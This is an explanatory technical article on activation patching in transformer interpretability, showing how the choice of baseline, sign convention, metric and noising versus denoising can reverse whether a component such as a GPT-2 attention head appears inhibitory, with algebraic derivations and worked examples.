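# How the choice of baseline affects whether activation patching shows a component as inhibitory

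## What activation patching measures and how its sign is read

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network are responsible for a given output. A researcher runs the network, replaces the output of one part with another value, continues the computation, and records how the final answer changes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into mechanisms people can follow. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis.

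The result is a signed number. Researchers usually take its size as a measure of how much the part matters, and use its sign to infer whether the part was supporting the answer (overwriting it weakens the answer) or suppressing it (overwriting it strengthens the answer). This inference can mislead because researchers can't simply remove a part from the network. They have to put something in its place, and the number depends on what they put there.

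### The residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. The stream starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer uses it to compute something that is added back to it. Attention heads add information from other positions in the text, while MLP layers add the result of a computation on one position alone. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still the usual test subject, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A component is any part whose output a researcher can replace: a head, an MLP layer, or a learned feature (a direction in the network's internal values identified by a separately trained tool). A component's output on a particular input is its activation.

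Since components only ever add to the stream, its final value is a plain sum:

final stream = token and position encoding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs

To predict the next token, the model rescales this sum at the last position (layer normalisation). Each token in the vocabulary has a fixed vector, and the dot product of that vector with the rescaled sum is the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, so the difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

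Apart from the rescaling, the readout is linear, so it makes sense to credit each component with a share of any logit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component that subtracts 1 from the logit of any repeated name. In a sentence that mentions John twice and Mary once, this component lowers John's logit by 1 and leaves Mary's unchanged, so Mary's logit minus John's rises by 1 whatever the other components contribute.

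### One experiment, step by step

The most heavily studied test case is indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model has to identify the name that occurs twice and output the other one. Their main metric was the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 examples it averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

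A patching experiment needs a second prompt. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) uses "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" as the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt differs in one word: its second half reads "Mary gave the bag to". The answer to the clean prompt is Mary and the answer to the corrupted prompt is John, but the metric stays the same for both, logit of Mary minus logit of John. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs:

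1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the clean prompt and stores the activations of every component. Suppose the logit difference comes out at 3.5.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher feeds in the corrupted prompt and records the logit difference. Suppose it is −3.5, since the model now prefers John.
3. In the patched run, the researcher feeds in the corrupted prompt again but overwrites the output of one head with its stored clean value. Everything after that head recomputes. Suppose the logit difference is now −2.5.

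Patching in this head's clean activation moved the logit difference 1.0 towards Mary. Zhang and Nanda divide this change by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Here the gap is 7.0, so the result is 0.14, which means the head restores about a seventh of the logit difference lost to the corruption. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes this normalised recovery as standard practice. The division does not change the sign as long as the clean run scores higher than the corrupted one. The researcher then repeats step 3 for each of the other 143 heads and averages the results over many prompts (500 in Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments).

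Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, which tests whether the behaviour needs the clean activation. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating noising as denoising in reverse, because the results depend on whether components work jointly or as substitutes for one another. Noising is now the default way to measure a component's importance, according to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026).

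Ablation is a related family of interventions on the clean run. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with its average over some dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another prompt. Noising with a corrupted prompt is therefore a resample ablation. The replacement value in an ablation is called the reference value, or baseline, and the input on which the rest of the network runs is called the background. All three ablations use the clean prompt as background and differ only in the reference value. In denoising, by contrast, the corrupted prompt supplies both the reference value and the background, so changing that prompt changes both.

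### Direct effects and effects through later components

A head's output can affect the logits directly, because it stays in the residual stream until the final readout. It can also affect them indirectly, because later heads and MLP layers read the stream, and what they write depends on its contents. Ordinary patching measures the direct and indirect effects together.

In the IOI task, some heads affect the output almost entirely indirectly. Wang and colleagues found one group of heads, the Name Movers, that attend to Mary's name and copy it to the output, and another group, the S-Inhibition heads, whose output steers the Name Movers' attention away from John. To separate direct from indirect effects, they used path patching, which replaces a head's activation only along chosen paths. They measured a head's direct effect on the logits by letting the change pass through the residual stream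 and the MLP layers, but not through any other attention head.

The direct effect and the total effect can differ a great deal, partly because later components compensate for damage, which is called self-repair. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Mover heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit after an ablation, minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Heimersheim and Nanda quote an estimate that self-repair restores about 70% of the loss. At that rate, if a head that directly adds 2.0 to the correct logit is removed, later components add back 1.4 and the logit falls by only 0.6. If they added back more than 2.0, the total effect would have the opposite sign to the direct effect.

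Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared direct contributions with patching effects in reward models, which give a whole answer a single score. In each of two models, Nadaf ranked 64 attention and MLP layers by their direct contribution to the score and by the size of their patching effect. On average, the two rankings were not positively correlated, with mean correlations of −0.26 and −0.03. In one model, the last MLP layers made the largest direct contributions but had patching effects near zero. The test used only one pair of answers for each of three categories and compared sizes, not signs, so it is weak evidence of how common the mismatch is, but it is enough to show that a component's direct contribution is a poor proxy for its patching effect.

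### Which way is negative

A difference between two runs has a sign only once someone has decided which run to subtract from which. The patching effect is

the metric with the component's clean activation − the metric with the reference value, on the same background

For noising, the effect is the metric on the clean run minus the metric on the patched run. For denoising, it is the metric on the patched run minus the metric on the corrupted run. If the metric rises as the answer gets stronger, a component whose clean activation helps the answer has a positive effect in both cases.

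Vaidvanathan and colleagues subtract in this order. In their measurements on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9, both counted from zero), a Name Mover, has an effect of +0.29 under noising and +2.58 under denoising. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which write in the opposite direction of the name they attend to, have noising effects of −1.25 and −0.83.

Many papers subtract in the opposite order. Wang and colleagues report the change in logit difference when they patch a head, so the value is negative for a helpful head and positive for heads 10.7 and 11.10. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* also subtracts the clean logit from the ablated one.

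The sign convention can even change within a paper. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 medium completes syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where the right answer is C and the tempting wrong answer is B. Their main experiments use denoising, and helpful heads score above zero. One of these is head 11.10 (unrelated to head 11.10 in GPT-2 small). In an appendix, they trace which earlier heads feed 11.10, this time using noising and reporting the change from the clean run. Four heads stand out with negative scores, which they explain mark a positive contribution. A reader who applied the sign convention from the main figures would mistake these four heads for inhibitory ones.

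| Work | Score | Sign for a helpful component |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Nanda | patched − corrupted | positive |
| Vaidvanathan and colleagues | clean − patched; patched − corrupted | positive |
| Nadaf | clean − patched | positive |
| Wang and colleagues | patched − clean | negative |
| *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* | ablated − clean | negative |
| Kim and colleagues, main experiments | patched − corrupted | positive |
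| Kim and colleagues, path patching | patched − clean | negative |

The order of subtraction is a convention, so all of these choices are valid. Before comparing results from papers that subtract in opposite orders, a reader has to flip the sign of one paper's results.

A head named for "suppression" or "inhibition" can still support the correct answer, because the name describes what the head does to a token or to another head's attention. Kim and colleagues call their head 11.10 a suppression head because its weights lower the logit of whatever token it attends to. In the syllogism, that token is the wrong answer, B, so the head supports the correct answer, C, and its patching effect is positive. Similarly, the S-Inhibition heads help Mary by inhibiting attention to John.

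### What a claim of inhibition leaves open

A component is suppressive, or inhibitory, if its patching effect on support for the answer is negative for a stated reference value, background and metric. Changing any one of these three can reverse the sign, even when the network and prompt stay the same, but papers often omit them when they report that a head "inhibits" an answer.

The sign of a head's effect can depend on the reference value. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to Mary's lead over John on this prompt and 1.5 on the average prompt, ignoring later components. Compared with zero, its effect is +1.0, so it supports Mary. Compared with its mean, its effect is −0.5, so it suppresses Mary. Both results are correct, because the first measures the head's full contribution and the second measures how that contribution differs from its average.

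The choice of metric can also change the sign. A head that lowers Mary's logit by 1 and John's by 2 raises the logit difference by 1, so it supports the answer, Mary, by that metric but suppresses it by Mary's logit alone.

The sign of a head's effect can depend on whether other heads are intact. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report a noising effect of −0.36 for head 11.2 in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, which makes the head suppressive in the intact model. When they ablated the Name Mover heads and measured again with the same reference value and the same logit-difference metric, the effect was +0.24.

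## Theory: how the reference value sets the sign

If the metric is linear in a component's output, a few lines of algebra show why changing the reference value can reverse the sign of the component's effect.

### The linear case

Take one prompt and hold every other component at its output on that prompt. Let the vector a be a head's output, and b the reference value that replaces it. Because the final residual stream is a sum, the swap changes the stream by b − a and by nothing else. If the final rescaling factor also stays fixed, then

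logit difference = w·a + a constant from all the other components

Here w is the readout direction: Mary's token vector minus John's, divided by the rescaling factor. The constant is the same before and after the swap, so it drops out of the difference:

patching effect = w·a − w·b = w·(a − b)

A negative effect therefore means that a raises Mary's lead less than b would. It doesn't mean that a lowers Mary's lead, which is true only if w·a is below zero.

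This formula appeared earlier in work that scores a model's input features rather than its internal components. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is w·(a − b), where w is the feature's weight, a is its value, and b is its average value. According to *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), a zero baseline gives a variable's contribution, while an average baseline gives its effect relative to the average.

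Some data have a natural reference. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which presents the scoring method DeepLIFT, uses all zeros for images of handwritten digits because their background is zero. For DNA sequences, it uses the expected frequencies of the four letters. It also advises using several references in some cases. An attention head's output has no similarly obvious reference.

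### One head, four reference values

Suppose a head contributes −1 to Mary's lead on the clean prompt, −2 on the average prompt, −3 on one corrupted prompt, X, and +0.5 on another, Y. All four values use the clean prompt's readout direction, Mary minus John, even if X or Y has a different right answer, because patching inserts the replacement activation into the clean run.

| Reference value | Its contribution, w·b | Patching effect, −1 − w·b | Apparent role |
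|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −1 | suppressive |
| Mean | −2 | +1 | supportive |
| Activation on X | −3 | +2 | supportive |
| Activation on Y | +0.5 | −1.5 | suppressive |

The head lowers Mary's lead by 1 in every row. This is worse for Mary than no output or the head's output on Y, but better than its usual output and much better than its output on X.

Two reference values give opposite signs exactly when the clean contribution lies between the contributions those values would produce. Zero and mean ablation therefore disagree whenever a head contributes in its usual direction but less strongly than usual. For example, a head that always suppresses, but by varying amounts, will look supportive under mean ablation on every prompt where it suppresses less than its average.

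*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025), a study of the attention heads that emerge when models learn to reason, writes an activation as a = μ + δ, where μ is the average over prompts and δ is this prompt's deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ. In the example, μ contributes −2 and δ contributes +1, so zero ablation gives their sum, −1, and mean ablation gives +1. Resampling gives w·(δ − δ′), where δ′ is the other prompt's deviation, because μ is in both the clean and borrowed activations and cancels. Of the three methods, only zero ablation measures the part of a head's effect that is the same on every prompt.

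Zero-ablation and mean-ablation results differ by w·μ on any prompt, so they should agree in models whose average activations are near zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports this pattern in accuracy scores. The two ablations' results correlated at 0.99 or better in five models with near-zero means, but only at 0.54 in GPT-2, whose means are often well away from zero.

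Averaging the effects of resampling over many random prompts gives the mean-ablation effect, w·(a − μ). Suppose five-sevenths of the reference prompts behave like X and two-sevenths like Y. The average contribution is then −2, as in the table, and the weighted average of the resampling effects (+2 for X and −1.5 for Y) is +1, although the effect of a single resample can be positive or negative.

### Averages over many prompts

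Papers usually report a patching effect averaged over a dataset, in which both the activation and the readout direction change from prompt to prompt. The formulas below are an original derivation from w·(a − b), not a published result. With E for the average over the dataset:

- Zero ablation gives E[w·a].
- Mean ablation gives E[w·(a − E[a])] = E[w·a] − E[w]·E[a].
- Independent resampling, which draws the other prompt at random, gives the same result as mean ablation, because the borrowed activation averages E[a] and has no relation to w.

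The second expression is a covariance. It measures whether the head's output shifts towards the right answer as the right answer changes, and is unaffected by any constant push.

If w is the same on every prompt, as when the metric is always the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", then E[w·a] equals E[w]·E[a] and the second expression is exactly zero. A head that lowers the "yes" logit by 1 on every prompt scores −1 under zero ablation and 0 under the other two, so only zero ablation shows it as inhibitory. Under the other two, every component averages zero, even one with large effects on individual prompts, because its positive and negative effects cancel.

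*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a similar cancellation in causal scrubbing, a method that tests an explanation of a network by resampling the activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Resampling can improve the model on some inputs and harm it on others, leaving the average unchanged and letting a wrong explanation pass the test. Plotting the effect on each prompt would expose the cancellation in both cases.

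If E[w] is zero, all three methods agree. This happens when the dataset is balanced, so that every prompt where Mary is the right answer and John the wrong one is matched by a prompt where the two are swapped. A constant push towards Mary then helps on half the prompts and hurts by the same amount on the other half.

A simplified dataset shows what happens between these cases. Let w be +1 when the correct name is Mary and −1 when it is John, and let the head's output be a single number, positive when it favours Mary. The head always lowers the correct name's score by 1, so it outputs −1 on Mary prompts and +1 on John prompts.

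| Prompts with Mary right | E[w] | E[a] | Zero ablation | Mean ablation or independent resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The head follows the same rule in all three rows, and only the mix of prompts differs.

The averages can even have opposite signs. With the same 75% mix, suppose a head pushes against Mary on every prompt, by 2 when Mary is right and by 3 when John is right. Zero ablation gives an average of −0.75, since the head usually hurts the right answer. Mean ablation gives +0.375, since the head's output moves in the right direction when the answer changes. The first number measures the head's overall influence on this dataset and the second measures its response to the answer, so a paper that reports only one of them as "the effect of the head" is incomplete.

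All of this assumes that the mean is taken over the test prompts, but often it isn't. Wang and colleagues took their means from sentences with three unrelated names, because some useful information, such as the fact that a name appears twice, is constant across IOI prompts and would survive in an average over them. They also computed a separate mean for each sentence template to preserve the grammar. If the readout direction is fixed, the average effect becomes w·(E[a] − μ_ref), where μ_ref is the mean over the reference prompts. A constant suppressor then has a nonzero average effect if it suppresses by a different amount on the reference prompts. It looks suppressive if it suppresses less there and supportive if it suppresses more.

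Wang and colleagues drew the names in their IOI sentences at random, so any name was about as likely to be right as wrong, and E[w] should be near zero. If the linear account is right, zero and mean ablation should then give nearly the same average logit difference on this task, and a large measured gap between them would point to nonlinearity. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and suggest that later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset. Even without such reliance, the term w·μ would add some noise, because it varies between prompts even when its average is zero.

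### Corrupted prompts that swap the answers

Many experiments use a matched corrupted prompt instead of a random one, and then the borrowed activation is no longer independent of w. In Nanda's IOI pair from the previous section, the corrupted prompt exchanges the right and wrong answers. Write a′ for the head's activation on that prompt and w′ for the prompt's own readout direction, its right answer minus its wrong one. Exchanging the answers reverses the direction, so w′ = −w if the rescaling factor is the same on both prompts. It follows (again an original derivation) that

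w·(a − a′) = w·a + w′·a′

The right-hand side is the sum of two zero-ablation effects, one for each prompt, with each prompt scored by its own right answer.

A head that lowers the right name by 1 on both prompts has an effect of −2. A head that lowers Mary by 1 on both prompts has an effect of 0, because it hurts the right answer on one prompt and helps it on the other. So a swapped pair filters out a fixed preference for one name and keeps effects that depend on which name is right, which makes it good for studying how a model tells the two names apart.

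The sign still depends on both prompts. Suppose X in the earlier example is the swapped prompt. The head contributes −3 to Mary's lead over John on that prompt, which is +3 for the right answer, John. Adding the head's −1 on the clean prompt gives −1 + 3 = +2, so the head looks supportive even though it suppresses the right answer on the clean prompt.

The doubling in the case of −2 occurs because the patch both removes true information and supplies false information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these effects deletion and spoofing. In their example, a classifier relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information is removed, the classifier should give each label a probability of one half. If the component instead carries its value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label, and the loss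 becomes infinite. In a swapped pair, the first term, w·a, is the effect of removing the true signal, and the second, w′·a′, is the effect of inserting the opposite one.

### What each reference value compares

Zero ablation compares the head's output with no output, so it fits a claim that the head's whole output, including its constant part, pushes the answer down. The usual objection, made in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), is that zero is an arbitrary value and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes an exception for units whose default value is zero, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder (a separately trained network that represents activations using a few active features at a time). Park and colleagues used zero ablation because their mathematics prompts varied too much in length and content for a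 faithful mean. They treat the results as evidence of what happens when heads are completely removed, not as exact estimates of mechanism.

Mean ablation compares a head's output on this prompt with its typical output, so it suits claims about what the head does differently here. Wang and colleagues describe the method as removing information that varies across the reference prompts and preserving what is constant, such as the fact that the head outputs a name.

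Li and Janson give a condition under which the mean is the constant that minimises the average squared change in output when substituted for a component. The model's output must be linear in the component's activation a, with a slope w that is independent of a. Under the same condition, however, E[w·a] equals E[w]·E[a], so the average signed effect of mean ablation is zero for every component and can't separate suppressors from supporters. Li and Janson's alternative, optimal ablation, searches for the constant that minimises the loss, which on the linear account is another choice of the baseline b.

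Resample ablation compares the head's output with its output on one other prompt, so it suits claims about the difference between two prompts. *Causal scrubbing* prefers it to zero and mean ablation for testing whether a component matters to an explanation, in part because those two take the model away from its normal activations in an unprincipled way. But using realistic activations doesn't make the sign any less dependent on the baseline, since the activations on X and Y are equally realistic and give opposite signs.

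### Where the linear account stops

The first departure from linearity is the final layer normalisation, which divides the stream by its standard deviation. Replacing a head changes this divisor. Suppose the stream's projection on Mary minus John is 35 and the divisor is 10, for a logit difference of 3.5. A head that writes nothing along this direction has a linear effect of zero. But if removing it lowers the divisor to 9.5, the logit difference rises to 3.68, giving the head an effect of −0.18. The head looks mildly suppressive only because its output increased the stream's standard deviation.

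Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much this matters in GPT-2 small. They compared two estimates of each attention head's direct effect on the correct token's logit, using 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. One estimate kept the rescaling factor fixed, and the other subtracted the head's output and recalculated the factor. The average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the recalculated effect. They then fine-tuned the model while replacing the standard deviations with fixed numbers, one normalisation at a time, and the gap fell to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning left the gap at 58%, so the drop came from removing layer normalisation.

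An error of that size could easily reverse the sign of a small effect, but the study averaged error sizes and did not count sign reversals. Other evidence suggests that larger effects keep their signs. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared linear readouts with patched direct effects for neurons in a late MLP layer, and the results differed only in magnitude. Wang and colleagues also tried approximations that accounted for the final normalisation, and the relation between their heads' attention and output stayed much the same.

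Later components are a second source of nonlinearity. The formula covers only a head's direct effect on the output, so it misses indirect effects such as those of the S-Inhibition heads. For a small change in activation, a researcher can replace w with the gradient of the metric with respect to the head's output, which accounts for the response of later layers. This can fail for a large change because the gradient varies between b and a. For instance, a Name Mover that already gives nearly all its attention to Mary can increase that attention only slightly.

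Attribution patching uses this gradient shortcut to approximate many patches at once. Baroni and colleagues found that removing layer normalisation did not significantly improve its accuracy, which suggests that most of its error comes from the attention and MLP layers. According to earlier work reviewed in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), patching estimates also contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations.

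The rule about opposite signs still holds in all these cases. On a fixed background, the patching effect is always the metric with *a* minus the metric with *b*, so two reference values give opposite signs exactly when the clean score lies between the two patched scores. The formulas for averages no longer hold, and μ no longer cancels.

The third limit is that patching can create activations the network never produces. A zero or mean baseline may itself be such an activation. Even a resampled activation, which is realistic by itself, can form an unrealistic combination with the rest of the clean run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple case in which natural activations fill a disc. Combining the first coordinate of one point in the disc with the second coordinate of another can produce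 a point outside it.

Grant and colleagues also construct a small circuit in which such an activation is misleading. Three units feed a score, each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and a positive score means class A. The two class-A inputs score 0.25 and 0.5, and the two class-B inputs score 0. Adding the difference between the class averages to the class-B inputs makes both of their scores positive, as intended, but one of these scores comes entirely from a unit that outputs zero on all four natural inputs.

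The same weights show how an average can fail as a reference value, though the paper does not include this calculation. Both class-A activations score above 0, but their mean scores 0. Mean ablation over class A therefore gives effects of +0.25 and +0.5, which average +0.375. Under the linear account with a fixed readout, that average must be exactly zero. Grant and colleagues stress that an unnatural activation can be harmless, for example when later layers ignore the unnatural part, so finding one does not by itself show that a sign is wrong.

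## Theory: why noising and denoising can give opposite signs

Noising and denoising compare the same two activations of a component on different backgrounds, the clean prompt for noising and the corrupted prompt for denoising. On the linear account, the background makes no difference and both give w·(a − b). In a real transformer, the two results can differ in size and sometimes in sign.

### Four runs and one identity

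The component and the background can each be clean or corrupted, which makes four possible runs:

| | Clean component | Corrupted component |
|---|---|---|
| Clean background | clean run | noised run |
| Corrupted background | denoised run | corrupted run |

With Y for the metric, the noising effect is the difference along the top row, Y(clean) − Y(noised), and the denoising effect is the difference along the bottom row, Y(denoised) − Y(corrupted). Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect leaves the interaction term:

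interaction = Y(clean) − Y(noised) − Y(denoised) + Y(corrupted)

So the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues derive this using causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's total effect among the routes it takes. The equation is arithmetic, so it holds for any network and metric. Their substantive claim is that denoising measures the effect of the component's change while everything else stays corrupted. Noising also includes how far the clean state of everything else amplifies, weakens or reverses that effect. Since noising is the default, most published importance scores include the interaction.

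Noising and denoising give opposite signs only if the interaction has the opposite sign to the denoising effect and is larger in magnitude. A researcher who has already patched in one direction can check this with one more patched run per component, which gives the other effect and the interaction. The same clean and corrupted runs can be reused for every component.

### A worked sign reversal

Suppose two heads, A and B, determine the metric as follows:

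Y = 3A + B − 2AB

Both heads output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Patching B gives these four runs:

| Run | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Noised | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Denoised | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The noising effect of B is 2 − 3 = −1, so B looks suppressive. Its denoising effect is 1 − 0 = +1, so B looks supportive. The interaction is 2 − 3 − 1 + 0 = −2.

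In this network, B adds 1 to the answer and removes 2 of the 3 that A adds. On the clean background, A is active, so B's net effect is 1 − 2 = −1. On the corrupted background, A is inactive, so B's effect is just +1. Both experiments are correct, because B suppresses the answer only when A is active. For values of A in between, B's effect is 1 − 2A, which changes sign at A = 0.5.

Patching A instead gives a noising effect of +1 and a denoising effect of +3, so A supports the answer in both directions. The interaction is still −2, because in a network with two parts each part is the other's whole background. Even a large interaction reverses the sign only if it outweighs the component's own effect.

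This pattern is familiar to epidemiologists. Vaidvanathan and colleagues mention a study of *H. pylori*, a stomach infection, in which alcohol consumption promoted infection in younger people and protected older people against it, so the sign of alcohol's effect depended on age.

### Why the background reaches every later layer

Patching a component does not isolate it from the rest of the model. Components only add to the residual stream, so whatever earlier layers wrote continues past the patched component to the later layers. The route around an attention head also includes the other heads in the same layer, which write to the stream at the same point. The route around an MLP layer is the stream as it stands after attention. In models such as Pythia, which run attention and the MLP in parallel, the route around a head also includes that layer's MLP.

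Right after the patch, the stream is the sum of the component's output and this bypass. In a noised run, the component's output is corrupted and the bypass is clean, while in a denoised run, the output is clean and the bypass is corrupted. Later layers read only the sum and process it nonlinearly, so the effect of the same output can depend on the bypass. For instance, an S-Inhibition head makes a difference only if the text contains the name John for the Name Movers to attend to.

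The names of these effects vary between fields. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, imagines withholding a drug from patients while giving each of them the aspirin they would have taken if treated, and calls the resulting change in recovery the natural indirect effect. In patching terms this is denoising, because the background stays untreated and only the mediator changes. VanderWeele calls the same quantity the pure indirect effect and uses "natural indirect effect" for the version with treatment given, which corresponds to noising. Vaidvanathan and colleagues follow VanderWeele. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the clash by calling the two effects the pure and the total natural indirect effect. The interaction is VanderWeele's "mediated interaction", which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes as the same four-term formula.

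### How large the interaction can be

Let δ_M be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and δ_B the same difference for its bypass. Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream at this point into the metric, with all the later layers inside it. Across the four runs the stream takes four values, which form the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

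interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ (its matrix of second derivatives) averaged over the parallelogram. The proof has two steps. The denoising effect adds up the slope of Ψ in the direction δ_M while the bypass stays corrupted, and the noising effect adds up the slope in the same direction while the bypass stays clean. The interaction is therefore the amount by which that slope changes as the bypass moves by δ_B, and a second derivative measures exactly this kind of change.

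A bound on the size follows:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × the largest curvature of Ψ in the parallelogram

The worked example meets the bound exactly. Both outputs change by 1 and the mixed second derivative of Y is −2 everywhere, so the interaction is −2 and the bound on its magnitude is 2.

The interaction is zero in three cases. In the first, the component has the same output on both prompts, so both patching effects are also zero. In the second, the bypass is the same on both prompts, so noising and denoising are the same experiment. In the third, the effects of the two changes add, which can happen even when Ψ is nonlinear. For example, A³ + B² is nonlinear in both A and B but has no interaction, because the effect of changing B doesn't depend on A.

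Final layer normalisation alone is enough to break additivity. The head in the earlier example writes nothing along Mary minus John, but it has an effect of −0.18 on the clean prompt because it raises the divisor from 9.5 to 10. If the corrupted prompt swaps the answers, so that the stream's projection is −35 instead of 35, and the head's clean output changes the divisor in the same way, the effect is −3.5 − (−3.68) = +0.18. The larger divisor moves the logit difference towards zero on both prompts, which lowers the difference when it is positive and raises it when it is negative. Noising and denoising therefore give opposite signs even though no later head or MLP layer has responded to the patch.

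In a model of any size, finding the largest curvature is much harder than doing the four runs, so the bound is more useful for explaining interactions than for ruling them out. The bound predicts that interactions grow as prompts move apart. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this on six heads in GPT-2 small by moving each head's patched activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. Its sign varied by head, and was negative for the Name Mover 9.9 and positive for the S-Inhibition head 8.6.

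### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Researchers explained the difference between noising and denoising with logic gates before anyone had written down the interaction term for patching. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the "Prize" logit when both words are present there. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising the head breaks the completion. Denoising the head does nothing, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron restores the answer completely, because its clean activation already reflects both words.

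This is an AND gate: the receiving component responds only if all of its inputs are present. In an OR gate any one input is enough. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes its own share. With two inputs that are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the effects of patching B are:

| Gate | Y | Noising effect of B | Denoising effect of B | Interaction |
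|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AB | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | A + B − AB | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| ADDER | A + B | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Noising therefore finds every edge (a connection from one component to another) that enters an AND or ADDER gate, and denoising finds every edge that enters an OR or ADDER gate. Noising can also find some of the edges into an OR gate, and denoising some of those into an AND gate. Suppose a search noises the edges into a two-input OR gate one at a time and leaves each one corrupted if the output doesn't change. It discards the first edge because the second is enough to preserve the output, then keeps the second because corrupting both would change the output. Which edge it keeps depends only on the order of the search.

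The AND pattern appears in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which reports that the attention layers with the largest effects, layers 24 and 21, disrupt the behaviour when noised far more than they restore it when denoised. For the OR pattern, *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result in an idealised model where several parts carry the same information. If each part carries enough to flip a decision, patching in any one of them flips it, yet removing any one changes nothing. The paper removes parts by editing weights rather than swapping activations, but redundancy has the same effect in both cases.

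Chen and colleagues classify edges by running a search in each direction. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. To check the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two edges into the same receiver and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. Removing two AND edges changed the output little more than removing one, removing one OR edge changed it very little, and removing two ADDER edges changed it much more than removing one. The AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, while the OR gates joined heads with the same function. However, if one search keeps many more edges than the other, the method mislabels some ADDER edges.

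None of the three gates can represent inhibition. In each of them, switching an input on either raises the output or leaves it unchanged, and this remains true however many of them are chained together. If the last gate supports the answer, no component in such a circuit can have a negative effect in either direction. A negative effect needs some form of NOT:

| Rule | Y | Noising effect of B | Denoising effect of B | Interaction |
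|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and not B | A − AB | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| A or not B | 1 − B + AB | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Worked example | 3A + B − 2AB | −1 | +1 | −2 |

In "A and not B", head B suppresses an answer only after head A has promoted it. Noising detects this suppression, but denoising doesn't. The reverse is true for "A or not B", where B suppresses the answer only if A is absent.

Under these rules, the sign of the interaction doesn't identify the mechanism. "A and not B" and an OR gate both have an interaction of −1, although B suppresses the output in the first and substitutes for A in the second. To tell them apart, a researcher needs both effects, with their signs.

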